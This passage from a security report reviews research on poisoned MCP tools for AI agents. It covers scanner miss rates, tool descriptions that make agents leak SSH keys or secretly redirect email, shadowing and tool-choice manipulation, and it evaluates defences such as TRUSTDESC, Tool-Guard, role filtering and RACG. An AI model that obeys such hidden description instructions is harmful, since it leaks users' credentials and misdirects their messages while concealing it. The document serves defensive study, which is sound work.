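Automatic scanning would avoid both problems if it worked. Hu and colleagues tested it in their February 2026 study, which defined 13 harmful behaviours that a tool's code might have. Five compromise private data: sending the user's request to an attacker, saving it in a local file for later theft, sending out local files, searching for credentials, and misusing them. Four damage data or code, by inserting false records, deleting files, deleting database records, or downloading an attacker's program. The other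 four make the agent slow or unusable, by taking over the main processor, taking over the graphics processor, delaying the tool's reply, or encrypting files.

The researchers then had language models write 100 tools for each behaviour. They ran each tool in a controlled environment to confirm that the harm occurred, and rejected any tool whose structure was too similar to an earlier one. This gave 1,300 standalone malicious tools. They also inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public MCP marketplaces. In a sample of 130 of these modified tools, all still did their advertised jobs while causing the harm. Each standalone tool cost one to three cents to produce with commercial models, so an attacker could afford to submit hundreds of variants.

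Hu and colleagues ran six scanners on both sets. To count false alarms, they also ran them on 4,846 ordinary tools from 1,147 code repositories. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns, and the other three use language models to examine agent tools. The miss rates below are averages over the 13 behaviours, and the false alarm rates are shares of the 1,147 repositories.

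| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools missed | Embedded malicious tools missed | Ordinary repositories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Bandit seems to do well on embedded tools, with only 14% missed, but it also flags 63% of ordinary repositories. Much of its success comes from flagging most of the code it scans, harmful or not. The scanners from Tencent and AntGroup do worse. Each catches about 37% of the embedded malicious tools and flags a similar share of the ordinary repositories, so a warning from either says almost nothing about whether a tool is malicious. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted false alarms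 per repository and misses per tool.)

Cisco's scanner, one of the six, is very good at catching a few kinds of poisoned tool. Among the standalone tools, it missed only 1% to 7% of those that sent data out, misused credentials or downloaded a program, but at least 91% of every other kind. A registry could use it to block these important attacks with very few complaints from honest publishers, as long as nobody took a clean result as proof of safety.

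Running all six scanners together catches the most malicious tools, but it also flags so many legitimate ones that few registries could review them all. If a registry received 10,000 tools, 100 of them with harmful code embedded, the combined scanners would catch about 92 of the 100 at the rates in the table, but they would also flag about 6,500 legitimate tools. Reviewers would have to read about 70 legitimate tools for each malicious one. Cisco's scanner alone would flag about 60 legitimate tools and 37 malicious ones, a manageable number to review, but the other 63 malicious tools would reach the public.

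Hu and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 0.814 for the combination. A scanner that flagged every tool would have scored higher, at about 0.86, because about 86% of the samples tested were malicious.

The test's harmful functions used artificial data and contacted only local addresses, so VirusTotal had no known attacker's server to recognise. It might do better against ClawHavoc, where many skills shared the same server and spread a well-known data-stealing program. Some of the 13 behaviours, such as a slow reply or heavy use of the processor, look like ordinary bad programming, so missing them might reasonably matter less to a registry. Some of the tools counted as false alarms could have been real attacks, although two of the researchers read 200 flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour. The study concerned code, so it gives no error rates for instructions hidden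 in a description or a skill.

Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners should compare a tool's description with its code. This could have flagged postmark-mcp, whose description gave no reason to copy every email to a stranger. Defenders can also run a tool in isolation and watch what it does, as Zenity did when it observed the skills.sh program stealing credentials. This can expose a program that isn't in the package, but only if the test sets off the trigger and the attacker's server delivers the program during the test.

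Neither method establishes much about a remote server, because its publisher keeps the code and can change it at any time. In OX's survey, 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled.

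## How a poisoned tool takes effect once the agent can see it

Once the host has put a poisoned tool's definition into the model's context, the attack can take effect in three ways. The agent may call the tool and run its harmful code, as happened with the emails sent through postmark-mcp. It may call the tool with arguments that contain private data, which then reach the publisher even if the code is harmless. The tool's description may also change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. This is called shadowing.

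Each route leaves a different trace in the host's log. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has the poisoned exchange-rate tool, `get_rate`. If the harm is in the code, the log shows a normal call with a currency and a date. If the arguments leak data, the log contains the stolen text, in a field nobody had a reason to check. If the tool shadows the ledger, the log may contain no call to `get_rate`, only a call to `add_entry` with the wrong account. An investigator who starts from that call will probably suspect the ledger server, the invoice or the model before a currency tool that the agent never used.

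### Two experiments with an addition tool

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two experiments with Cursor, a popular host for coding agents. The first demonstrated leaking data through a tool's arguments, and the second demonstrated shadowing. In both, the malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers.

In the first experiment, the tool took the two numbers and a third argument, a free-text side note that addition doesn't need. Its description began with a plain sentence about adding numbers. A longer passage, marked as important, then told the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents as the side note. One file held Cursor's own MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. The passage also falsely claimed that the tool would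 not work otherwise, and told the model to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files.

The agent read both files and put their contents in the side note. The tool's code was one line that added the numbers, so a scanner looking for harmful code would have found none. The code didn't have to steal anything, because a server receives whatever the model writes in the arguments. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full argument. Huang and colleagues later used a close copy of this attack as the first of four in their test of MCP hosts.

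For the second experiment, Invariant Labs also connected a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The addition tool's description now contained a false technical rule that every email had to go to one address, supposedly to avoid a delivery problem, and that the model had to write the real recipient in the body. The description also contained a warning that the application would otherwise crash and lose data, and a request not to tell the user. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address. It didn't need to call the addition tool to do so. In the interaction log, the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

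Invariant Labs, which develops security products for agents, doesn't report how many attempts it made. Its experiments show that both attacks were possible in Cursor in April 2025, but not how often they would have worked. They also show that the attacker's tool needs little access of its own, because the agent could already read files in the first experiment and the operator had already connected an email tool in the second. A publisher could also add the hidden text after the operator had approved a harmless version.

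### Why descriptions affect the choice of tool

Because the model can't check a description against the tool's code, it has no easy way to tell a false rule about email addresses from honest advice such as `add_entry`'s reference to `list_accounts`. Descriptions can also affect which tool the model chooses when several could do the same job. Ye and colleagues give the example of two real MCP servers, Context7 and exa-mcp-server, which both look up programming documentation. The Exa tool's description praises the quality of its results and strongly encourages its use for any task involving code. The model may then choose it even when the user has asked for Context7. Ye and colleagues count such wording as a form of tool poisoning. Under the wider definition used here, it is only pushy advertising unless the tool also works against its users. But an attacker can use the same effect to get an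 agent to run harmful code.

In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) measured how far wording alone can change an agent's choice of tool. They gave an agent 10 or 20 tools, including an honest one suited to the user's request and an attacker's tool that appeared to do the same thing. A language model had rewritten the description of the attacker's tool over many rounds, guided by which versions a test agent preferred. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's tool.

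The test agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B. With 10 tools, it chose the rival in 88.65% of tests on one collection of tasks and 87.94% on another, and with 20 tools in 80.14% on both. The descriptions also worked on models that had played no part in the rewriting:

| Model | First collection | Second collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.13% | 90.07% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 90.78% | 74.46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.43% | 78.01% |
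| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.18% | 75.18% |

An agent that picked at random between two equally suitable tools would choose the attacker's half the time, so the wording accounts for only about 24 to 42 percentage points of these rates. A harder test, in which three honest tools also suited the request, provides better evidence. The agent chose the attacker's tool in 75.88% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

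Dai and colleagues built no harmful tools, so their rates measure how often an agent would run an attacker's code, not how often harm would follow. They asked people to rank six tool descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description had an average rank of 4.03, and the one by Dai and colleagues had 4.00. A description of this kind contains no instruction to steal anything, so even a careful reader has little to object to.

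Long tasks can make it harder for the attacker to control which tool the agent chooses. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a fake translation tool whose description told the agent to use it whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. They placed that text at different points in a 20-round task and ran each version 20 times. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the attack sometimes succeeded when the text appeared in early rounds, but almost never when it appeared later. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, it failed from the start.

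Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model was overlooking the condition as its context grew. To check, they wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning so that it always began by mentioning the corrupted text. The success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B then rose to about 90% and stayed high across the rounds. Evidently the model could follow the poisoned description all along, but hadn't connected it with the text it was reading.

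SEAL, their own attack, leads the model to produce such an opening by itself. They tried it in seven kinds of multi-step task, such as planning with maps and recommending films. On Qwen-2.5-7B, one version of SEAL worked in 75% of runs, while by their figures for the seven tasks the ordinary attack worked in about 8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the ordinary attack already worked in about 73% of runs, and SEAL raised that to about 90%. Some models seem to forget a poisoned description during a long task and others don't, so an operator can't rely on the attack fading. (The percentages imply only 52 runs for each attack on each model.)

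Zhou and colleagues report that the attack also had relatively high success on a broad range of models they hadn't used to prepare it, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How often shadowing works

Shadowing has been tested more extensively, though on older models. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in total. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model a harmless request. The attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned tool's description. The poisoned tool never ran. The abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but the paper's counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

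Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. The most effective type, which succeeded in 46.7% of cases, kept the action the user requested but changed one of its arguments, as in Invariant Labs' redirected email. A changed argument is probably the hardest for both the model and the user to notice, since the call still looks like the one the user wanted. Attacks in which the user asked for the poisoned tool's advertised function, such as the current time, and the agent misused a different tool instead succeeded in 36.7% of cases. Descriptions disguised as a background rule, which made the agent call a tool the user hadn't asked for, succeeded in 26.7%. Later, on another benchmark, *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used altered descriptions to get agents to call a tool with attacker-chosen arguments in 95.32% of tests.

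Attack success rates in MCPTox varied widely between models. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini, 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 14.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, which they tested with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8b model, and by at least 22 percentage points for each of the three larger ones. Size predicts vulnerability less well, since the attacks worked less often on the 235b model than on the 32b one, and less often on the 14b than on the 8b.

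Attacks rarely failed because the model recognised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, and it did so in less than 3% of cases. Usually the models ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these as failures because they were testing attacks that leave the poisoned tool unused, but such a call would help an attacker who had put harmful code behind the tool.

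MCPTox also shows that an attack has to suit the place where the model reads it. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, the moved instructions succeeded in 0.1% of cases with reasoning on and in none with it off. A tool result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a tool description is one of many that have been there from the start. A poisoned description therefore has to give the model an occasion to act on it. A low success rate for one kind of injection doesn't show that a model is safe from the other.

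In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced MCPTox's largely hand-written descriptions with ones that a language model improved automatically. They tested 12 model settings on the 548 cases in which a background rule makes the agent call a trusted tool. Some of their results are below.

| Model | Hand-written descriptions | Automatically improved descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
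| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8b, reasoning off | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The automatic method raised the rate a great deal on some models and hardly at all on others. Li and colleagues put most emphasis on GPT-3.5-turbo, where the rate rose by 36 points to the highest in the test. But this result is the least reliable, because its starting figure doesn't match the earlier study. MCPTox reported between 1.2% and 6.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo on this type of attack, depending on the wording, while Li and colleagues report 48.2% for what appear to be the same cases. Their starting figures for the other models are much closer to MCPTox's, so the results for o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are better evidence that automation can strengthen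 shadowing.

These rates are better evidence about current agents for tool choice than for shadowing. The tests of tool choice include fairly recent models, with GPT-5 and Qwen3.8-27B in *Spoofing the Toolbox* and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *SEAL*. MCPTox and MCP-ITP, the two large tests of shadowing, include only models from 2025 or earlier. None of the four attacked a Claude model newer than 3.7 Sonnet. All four used tools with short descriptions, and Zhou and colleagues leave skills to future research. The rates may not apply to skills, because a skill's publisher can include far more text.

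### Replacing the publisher's description

As a defence, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect tool descriptions before the model read them. It caught all the cruder injections in their comparison and flagged no legitimate tools, but it missed every description written for SEAL. Those descriptions looked like ordinary advice on handling damaged text or conflicting information. SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to resist injected instructions, reduced SEAL's success rate by only about 2 percentage points in one version of the attack and 12 in the other.

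Ye and colleagues' system, TRUSTDESC, discards every publisher's description and writes a new one from the tool's code, so it doesn't have to recognise bad descriptions. It first finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and collects the other functions it uses. A language model removes the parts that can never run for this tool and summarises the rest. Publishers could also hide messages in the code, so before the summary the system deletes all comments, shortens names to 20 characters and removes words of praise from them. An agent then tries the tool on small tasks, and the system drops any claim the trial disproves.

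With Gemini-3-Flash, one description cost $0.013 and took 25.7 seconds to produce. Claude-4.5-Sonnet cost about eight times as much and took 52 seconds. An operator pays this once, when installing the tool. The new descriptions barely changed the cost of running tasks, and agents completed slightly more tasks with them than with the originals.

Ye and colleagues then collected seven published attacks, including two addition tools like those of Invariant Labs. None of the seven new descriptions contained the hidden instructions or misleading praise. This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers compared the old and new texts by reading them and did not run an agent against the attacks. The sample is also small, so a method that failed on one attack in four would still pass all seven about 13% of the time.

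Their test of an attacker who knows about the defence is more informative. They had a language model spend 15 rounds renaming the functions and variables in copies of 12 tools to make the generated descriptions more attractive. The agent chose the renamed copies between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The attacker gained an advantage in some rounds, but the rate didn't climb as the rounds went on.

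An accurate description doesn't ensure a safe choice, though. When Ye and colleagues removed the security checks from a tool and offered it beside the original, the agent still chose the weakened version 41.6% of the time.

TRUSTDESC also needs the code, and its current version handles only Python and TypeScript. Ye and colleagues dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because these were remote or required a paid account. An operator who relied on TRUSTDESC would have to give up most remote servers or accept their descriptions unchecked.

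### Planning without the other tools' descriptions

Tool-Guard, the system Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Think Twice Before You Act*, keeps the publishers' descriptions but stops them from affecting other tools. It would handle Invariant Labs' redirected email roughly as follows.

At first the model sees every tool, follows the false rule and proposes an email to the attacker's address. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its arguments come from the user or from earlier tool results. The checks leave out all tool descriptions, so the attacker can't use them to justify the call. The attacker's address came from neither the user nor an earlier result, so the call should fail. Tool-Guard then puts the email tool on a separate list and has the model plan the step again, once with only that list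 visible and once with only the remaining tools. With only the separate list visible, the model sees the email tool without the addition tool's description and can propose the right recipient.

Tool-Guard isolates the trusted tool rather than the poisoned one because it can identify only the tool the agent was about to misuse, not the description that caused the bad call. Separating that tool from all the others breaks the connection between it and the poisoned description, whichever tool that description belongs to. Both lists stay available, so the agent can still send email.

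Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 76 tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely use, to make the agent do things like send money to the attacker or forward emails. Over five runs with Tool-Guard, the attack success rate averaged 0.82% on GPT-4o-mini, 1.54% on GPT-4o and 0.40% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested attackers who knew how the defence worked, and the strongest of these succeeded in 15 tasks (15.45%) without Tool-Guard and two (2.06%) with it.

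That last test used GPT-4o-mini, on which the original attack worked in only 10.31% of tasks even without a defence. In MCPTox, attacks on the same model had a success rate of 61.8%. The two benchmarks use different tools and wording, and MCPTox tailors each attack to a particular request. An attack success rate therefore describes a model in a particular test, and an operator can't treat it as the chance that a given poisoned tool will succeed against a given agent.

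When there was no attack, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. An average banking task took 15 seconds instead of four. That delay may be acceptable for paying an invoice, but less acceptable for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

The defence also protects the user's money better than the user's work, because an attacker who can no longer steal anything may still prevent the agent from finishing its job. With Tool-Guard on, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62% of tasks when nobody was attacking and 38% under attack. For GPT-4o the figures were 69% and 55%.

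Shi and colleagues also ran the checks without isolated planning. On GPT-4o the attack success rate stayed at 2.06%, but task completion fell from 72% to 56% without an attack and from 59% to 27% under attack. So the checks stop the harmful calls, and isolation lets the agent carry on afterwards. Hiding the misused tool gave completion rates in between, at 63% and 41%, because the agent often needed that tool for legitimate work. The other models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also from 2025 or earlier.

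### What both defences leave open

TRUSTDESC and Tool-Guard both deal with shadowing, and both should make it harder to leak data through a tool's arguments. TRUSTDESC would remove the instruction to copy key files into the side-note argument, though the argument would remain because the code declares it. Reading an SSH key to add two numbers should fail Tool-Guard's check against the user's request.

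Manipulated choice is harder for Tool-Guard to catch. If the user wants to send an email and the agent picks the attacker's email tool over the legitimate one, the call fits the request and the arguments are correct, so both checks should pass. TRUSTDESC removes the exaggerated wording, but if the attacker has copied the legitimate tool's code, the two generated descriptions will be very similar, and the agent may still pick the copy about half the time.

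Poisoned output also gets past TRUSTDESC, which changes only what the model reads before a call. Tool-Guard checks the calls that follow, but one of its two checks accepts arguments that come from earlier tool results. If `get_rate` returned a false bank account number along with the exchange rate, and the agent then tried to pay that account, this check would accept the number. The other check might still reject the payment, but Shi and colleagues tested only poisoned descriptions.

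The largest gap is harmful code, which both teams exclude. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker changes a tool's description but not its behaviour. Ye and colleagues assume that the code does nothing overtly malicious, arguing that antivirus programs and code scanners can catch such behaviour before installation, but scanner tests by Hu and colleagues contradict that argument.

A tool like postmark-mcp would therefore probably pass Tool-Guard, because the server added the extra copy of the email only after the model had written a correct call. A description generated from the code might have mentioned the copy, but Ye and colleagues didn't test that, and the model would still have had to see it as a reason not to send the email. Neither defence can stop a local server that causes harm as soon as the host starts it.

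## Filtering tools by role

Per-role filtering controls which agents receive a tool, without changing the tool's description or code. The operator gives each agent a role, such as bookkeeping or customer support, and a program outside the model passes on only the tools that the role may use. An agent can't follow a poisoned description of a tool outside its role because it never receives that description.

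### The rule and its two checks

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a filter of this kind for MCP. Every tool has one or more attributes, which are labels such as payments, analytics or messaging, and every role has a set of allowed attributes. If attr(t) stands for the attributes of tool t, and A(r) for the attributes allowed to role r, the tools visible to that role are:

V(r) = {t : attr(t) ∩ A(r) ≠ ∅}

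An agent sees every tool that has at least one of its role's allowed attributes. If the bookkeeping role is allowed "documents" and "ledger", its agent sees `read_file` and `add_entry`, but not a refund tool labelled "payments". It also sees a tool labelled both "ledger" and "payments". A stricter operator could require all of a tool's attributes to be in the allowed set.

Uppala's filter runs in a proxy, a program between the agents and the MCP servers. Each agent presents a signed token stating its role, and a policy file lists the attributes for each role. When the agent's host requests the tool list, the proxy returns only V(r). When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the attributes again before forwarding the call.

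The two checks stop different attacks. If the proxy checked only calls, the poisoned description would still reach the model and could change how the agent uses a trusted tool (shadowing). If it checked only the list, the model could still call a tool that wasn't on it, using a name it invented or read in an attacker's email, and a server with no check of its own would run the call. Checking calls also blocks removed tools in the minutes after an operator narrows a role, when the host may still be using an old copy of the list.

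A simpler alternative is to tell the model in the system prompt which tools it may use. The model still reads every description, and the restriction holds only if the model obeys it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on a model this way. Even if the model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions, an attacker can look for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that it will always obey. Uppala makes a similar point about databases, which themselves control which rows a user may read.

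### A written allowlist compared with a filter

Uppala's experiment, published in May 2026, measured how often models obey such a prompt. It used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. Fifty tasks named the forbidden operation, 50 implied it, 50 included a claim of special authority, and 50 put a harmless request before the forbidden one. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

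Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it saw all the tools from the permitted and forbidden areas, 71 to 182 in total, with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but a system prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorized tool.

| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Filter |
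| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. Any model would get the same result as long as the proxy works and the attributes are right.

In the condition with no guidance, nobody had told the models that any tool was forbidden, so those figures are less alarming than they look. An agent that picks the refund tool when asked for a refund is doing what it was built for. Uppala's abstract wrongly suggests that models chose forbidden tools at these rates despite instructions. The allowlist figures are better evidence, because models given a clear written prohibition still broke it in 4% to 37% of cases. A newer model doesn't necessarily obey better, since Haiku 4.5 broke the rule more often than the older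 Llama 3.1. Haiku was worst at resisting claims of authority, which succeeded in 22% of cases even with the allowlist.

Even the allowlist figures are probably too high, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. A sensible agent would have declined to issue the refund, but these agents had to choose between a forbidden tool and an irrelevant one. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases with either the written allowlist or the filter, although these requests may have been easier than the adversarial tasks. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases with the allowlist and 86% with the filter, while Llama made none in 13% with the allowlist and 29% with the filter. In the other 71% of cases with the filter, Llama's call must have been to a permitted tool that couldn't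 do the job.

The filter had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% without guidance to 82.1% with the filter, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%, which is about 15 more failed requests. The proxy didn't block any authorized calls, so Qwen's drop must have come from how it handled the changed tool list. Haiku succeeded on only 16.4% of requests without the filter and 18.6% with it, which suggests a problem with the scoring or the set-up. The proxy added little delay, with a median processing time of about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

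The study has one author and tested three small models, so its percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The case for the filter doesn't depend on the exact figures, because a prompt would have to work every time to match the filter.

A more serious limitation for this report is that none of the tools in the experiment was malicious. Uppala explicitly excludes malicious tool descriptions, stolen signing keys and delegation to agents with wider access. The tests therefore show that filtering keeps an agent inside its role when a request would take it outside that role, but not that filtering stops a poisoned tool. The case for that rests mostly on an argument about numbers.

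### How filtering should limit a poisoned tool

Filtering should reduce the number of agents that load a poisoned tool (its exposure) and the number of other tools that its hidden instructions can misuse in each of those agents (its reach).

A hypothetical company has 60 agents, with 12 in each of five roles. One of its 50 tools is poisoned. Without a filter, every agent loads all 50 tools. With a filter, only one role can see the poisoned tool, which is one of that role's eight tools.

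| | No filter | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that load the poisoned tool | 60 | 12 |
| Other tools it can reach in each agent | 49 | 7 |
| Combinations of agent and reachable tool | 2,940 | 84 |

The number of combinations falls by a factor of 35. Having fewer agents accounts for a factor of five, and shorter tool lists for a factor of seven.

The company's risk doesn't necessarily fall that far. The count treats a payment tool and a calendar lookup as equal, and if the payment tool is among the remaining seven, the attacker has lost very little. The attacker may also need only one success. Suppose the attack works on each agent with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it works on at least one agent is then:

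without the filter, 1 − 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 99.8%

with the filter, 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If the attack works only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one breach falls from about 45% to 11%. In both cases the filter cuts the expected number of victims to a fifth, but it is much better at preventing a first breach when the attack is unreliable. Agents that run the same model may also resist the attack or fall for it together, in which case reducing their number does little to prevent a first breach.

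The attacker can also choose to poison a general-purpose tool that every role might need, such as a search tool or a currency converter. If all five roles could see the poisoned tool and each had eight tools, filtering would reduce the number of combinations to 60 × 7 = 420, a factor of seven instead of 35. General-purpose tools are therefore the better target in a company that filters by role.

### Where the argument is weak

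Filtering doesn't protect an agent whose role includes the poisoned tool. For example, an operator might naturally assign an exchange-rate tool such as `get_rate` to the bookkeeping role, which would expose the agents that can write to the ledger. Filtering makes agents in other roles safer, but those agents are less useful to the attacker.

To steal private data, an attacker needs an agent that can read it and a way to send it out. Keeping these two capabilities in separate roles may not prevent the theft, because a poisoned tool can send the data out itself. In the first experiment by Invariant Labs, the addition tool's own server received the SSH key as an argument. A role that can read private files and use one poisoned tool therefore already has everything the attack requires. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep all tools from untrusted publishers out of any role that handles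 private data. Few jobs can be divided this way. A bookkeeper, for example, has to both read invoices and look up exchange rates.

The filter also depends on who supplies the attributes. Uppala's proxy adds them to the usual MCP definition, so somebody has to write them. If the operator copies them from the publisher's listing, the publisher decides which agents see the tool. Under the formula above, a publisher can get a tool into more roles by giving it more attributes, since an extra attribute never hides a tool. The stricter rule, which requires every attribute to match, removes that incentive, but the publisher can still pick the most widely allowed attribute.

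Having a language model assign the labels doesn't solve this, because the model relies on the publisher's description. Labelling is difficult even when the tools are honest. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 3,264 tools into "read", "write" and "administer" from their names and descriptions. An independent reviewer checked 150 of the tools and agreed with 82% of the labels. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the reviewer thought a tool labelled "write" should have been "administer". Such errors would give agents more power than the operator intended.

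Delegation can widen an agent's access without breaking the filter's rules. Suppose the bookkeeping agent has no payment tool but can ask a payments agent to settle an invoice. A poisoned description that controls the bookkeeping agent can then cause a payment. The payments agent has never seen the description, and its call passes both checks because its role allows payments. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next. A filter that checks only the calling agent's role can't enforce this.

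Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before an attacker does. The operator draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a place that the second reads. Agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because a reply can also carry instructions. To avoid drawing arrows everywhere, Parisel scores how far apart two resources are in the company's hierarchy:

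distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. When F is 1, two resources that share only the whole company (D = 0) are 0.5 apart, and two in the same department (D = 1) are 0.125 apart. The operator keeps an arrow only if the largest distance between the resources the two agents can act on meets a chosen threshold.

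Each agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If the 12 exposed agents in Parisel's invented company could reach a role with eight other tools, the poisoned tool's reach would be 15 tools instead of seven. The method is cautious because an arrow shows only that influence is possible, not that an attack along it would work. Parisel doesn't test the theory on a real company.

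Finally, hiding `get_rate` from the model doesn't stop the tool's code from running if a host still starts the server. Moving all the servers behind a central proxy protects the users' own computers, but the code may then run close to the credentials for every role.

### Filtering by task step

A role covers many tasks, and most tasks need only some of its tools. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that comments on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then summarises it. Commenting requires permission to write in one box, while summarising requires only permission to read. A fixed role would have to grant both permissions during both tasks.

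Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, choose the visible tools afresh before every step. In their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its cost and its risk. A risky tool also needs an authorization, such as a confirmed recipient. RACG searches for the best path of tool calls from the current state to the user's goal, and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It picks the path with the lowest score:

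score = total cost + λ × total risk

Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4, and the operator sets λ according to how much risk matters. If every call counts as 1, a path that is five steps longer but avoids one high-risk tool ties with the shorter path at λ = 5/4 and is preferred at any higher value.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a colleague's email. The agent sees a search tool, then a reading tool, then a drafting tool. The sending tool stays hidden until the state includes a confirmed recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the sending tool never appears, so the agent can't follow an instruction in the email to forward it to a stranger.

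RACG should also weaken shadowing. `get_rate` would appear only when the agent needed an exchange rate, and its description would normally be gone by the time `add_entry` appeared. But anything the model had already written under the description's influence would stay in the context. Iyer and Babu didn't test poisoned descriptions. They assume that attackers can't alter the contracts, so the operator would have to write or check the contract of every outside tool.

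The benchmark has 100 tools, 26 of them risky. The main attack test used 80 tasks, with three attacks each, and a scripted agent that obeyed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step, on average | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those able to run in the current state | 1.51 | 75% |
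| Those for the next step of the shortest path | 0.20 | 25% |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

These results give reason for caution about the exposure-and-reach argument, because which tools stayed visible mattered more than how many. Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. RACG left almost as many risky tools visible as the method above it in the table, but it stopped all the attacks that method let through.

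Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier. For every model, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The 25% comes from the 20 tasks, out of 80, that were designed to contain a risky shortcut, so the agreement between models is less impressive than it looks. RACG used about 17% more tokens, and all the models completed the tasks that required a risky tool.

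The protection depends on where authorizations come from. When Iyer and Babu let injected text create the authorization itself, RACG's failure rate returned to 25%. Some of the benchmark's own authorizations also seem too easy to obtain, since reading an email, for example, counts as approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and they name testing on independent benchmarks as future work. According to Parkinson and colleagues, AgenTRIM also restricts the tools exposed at each step.

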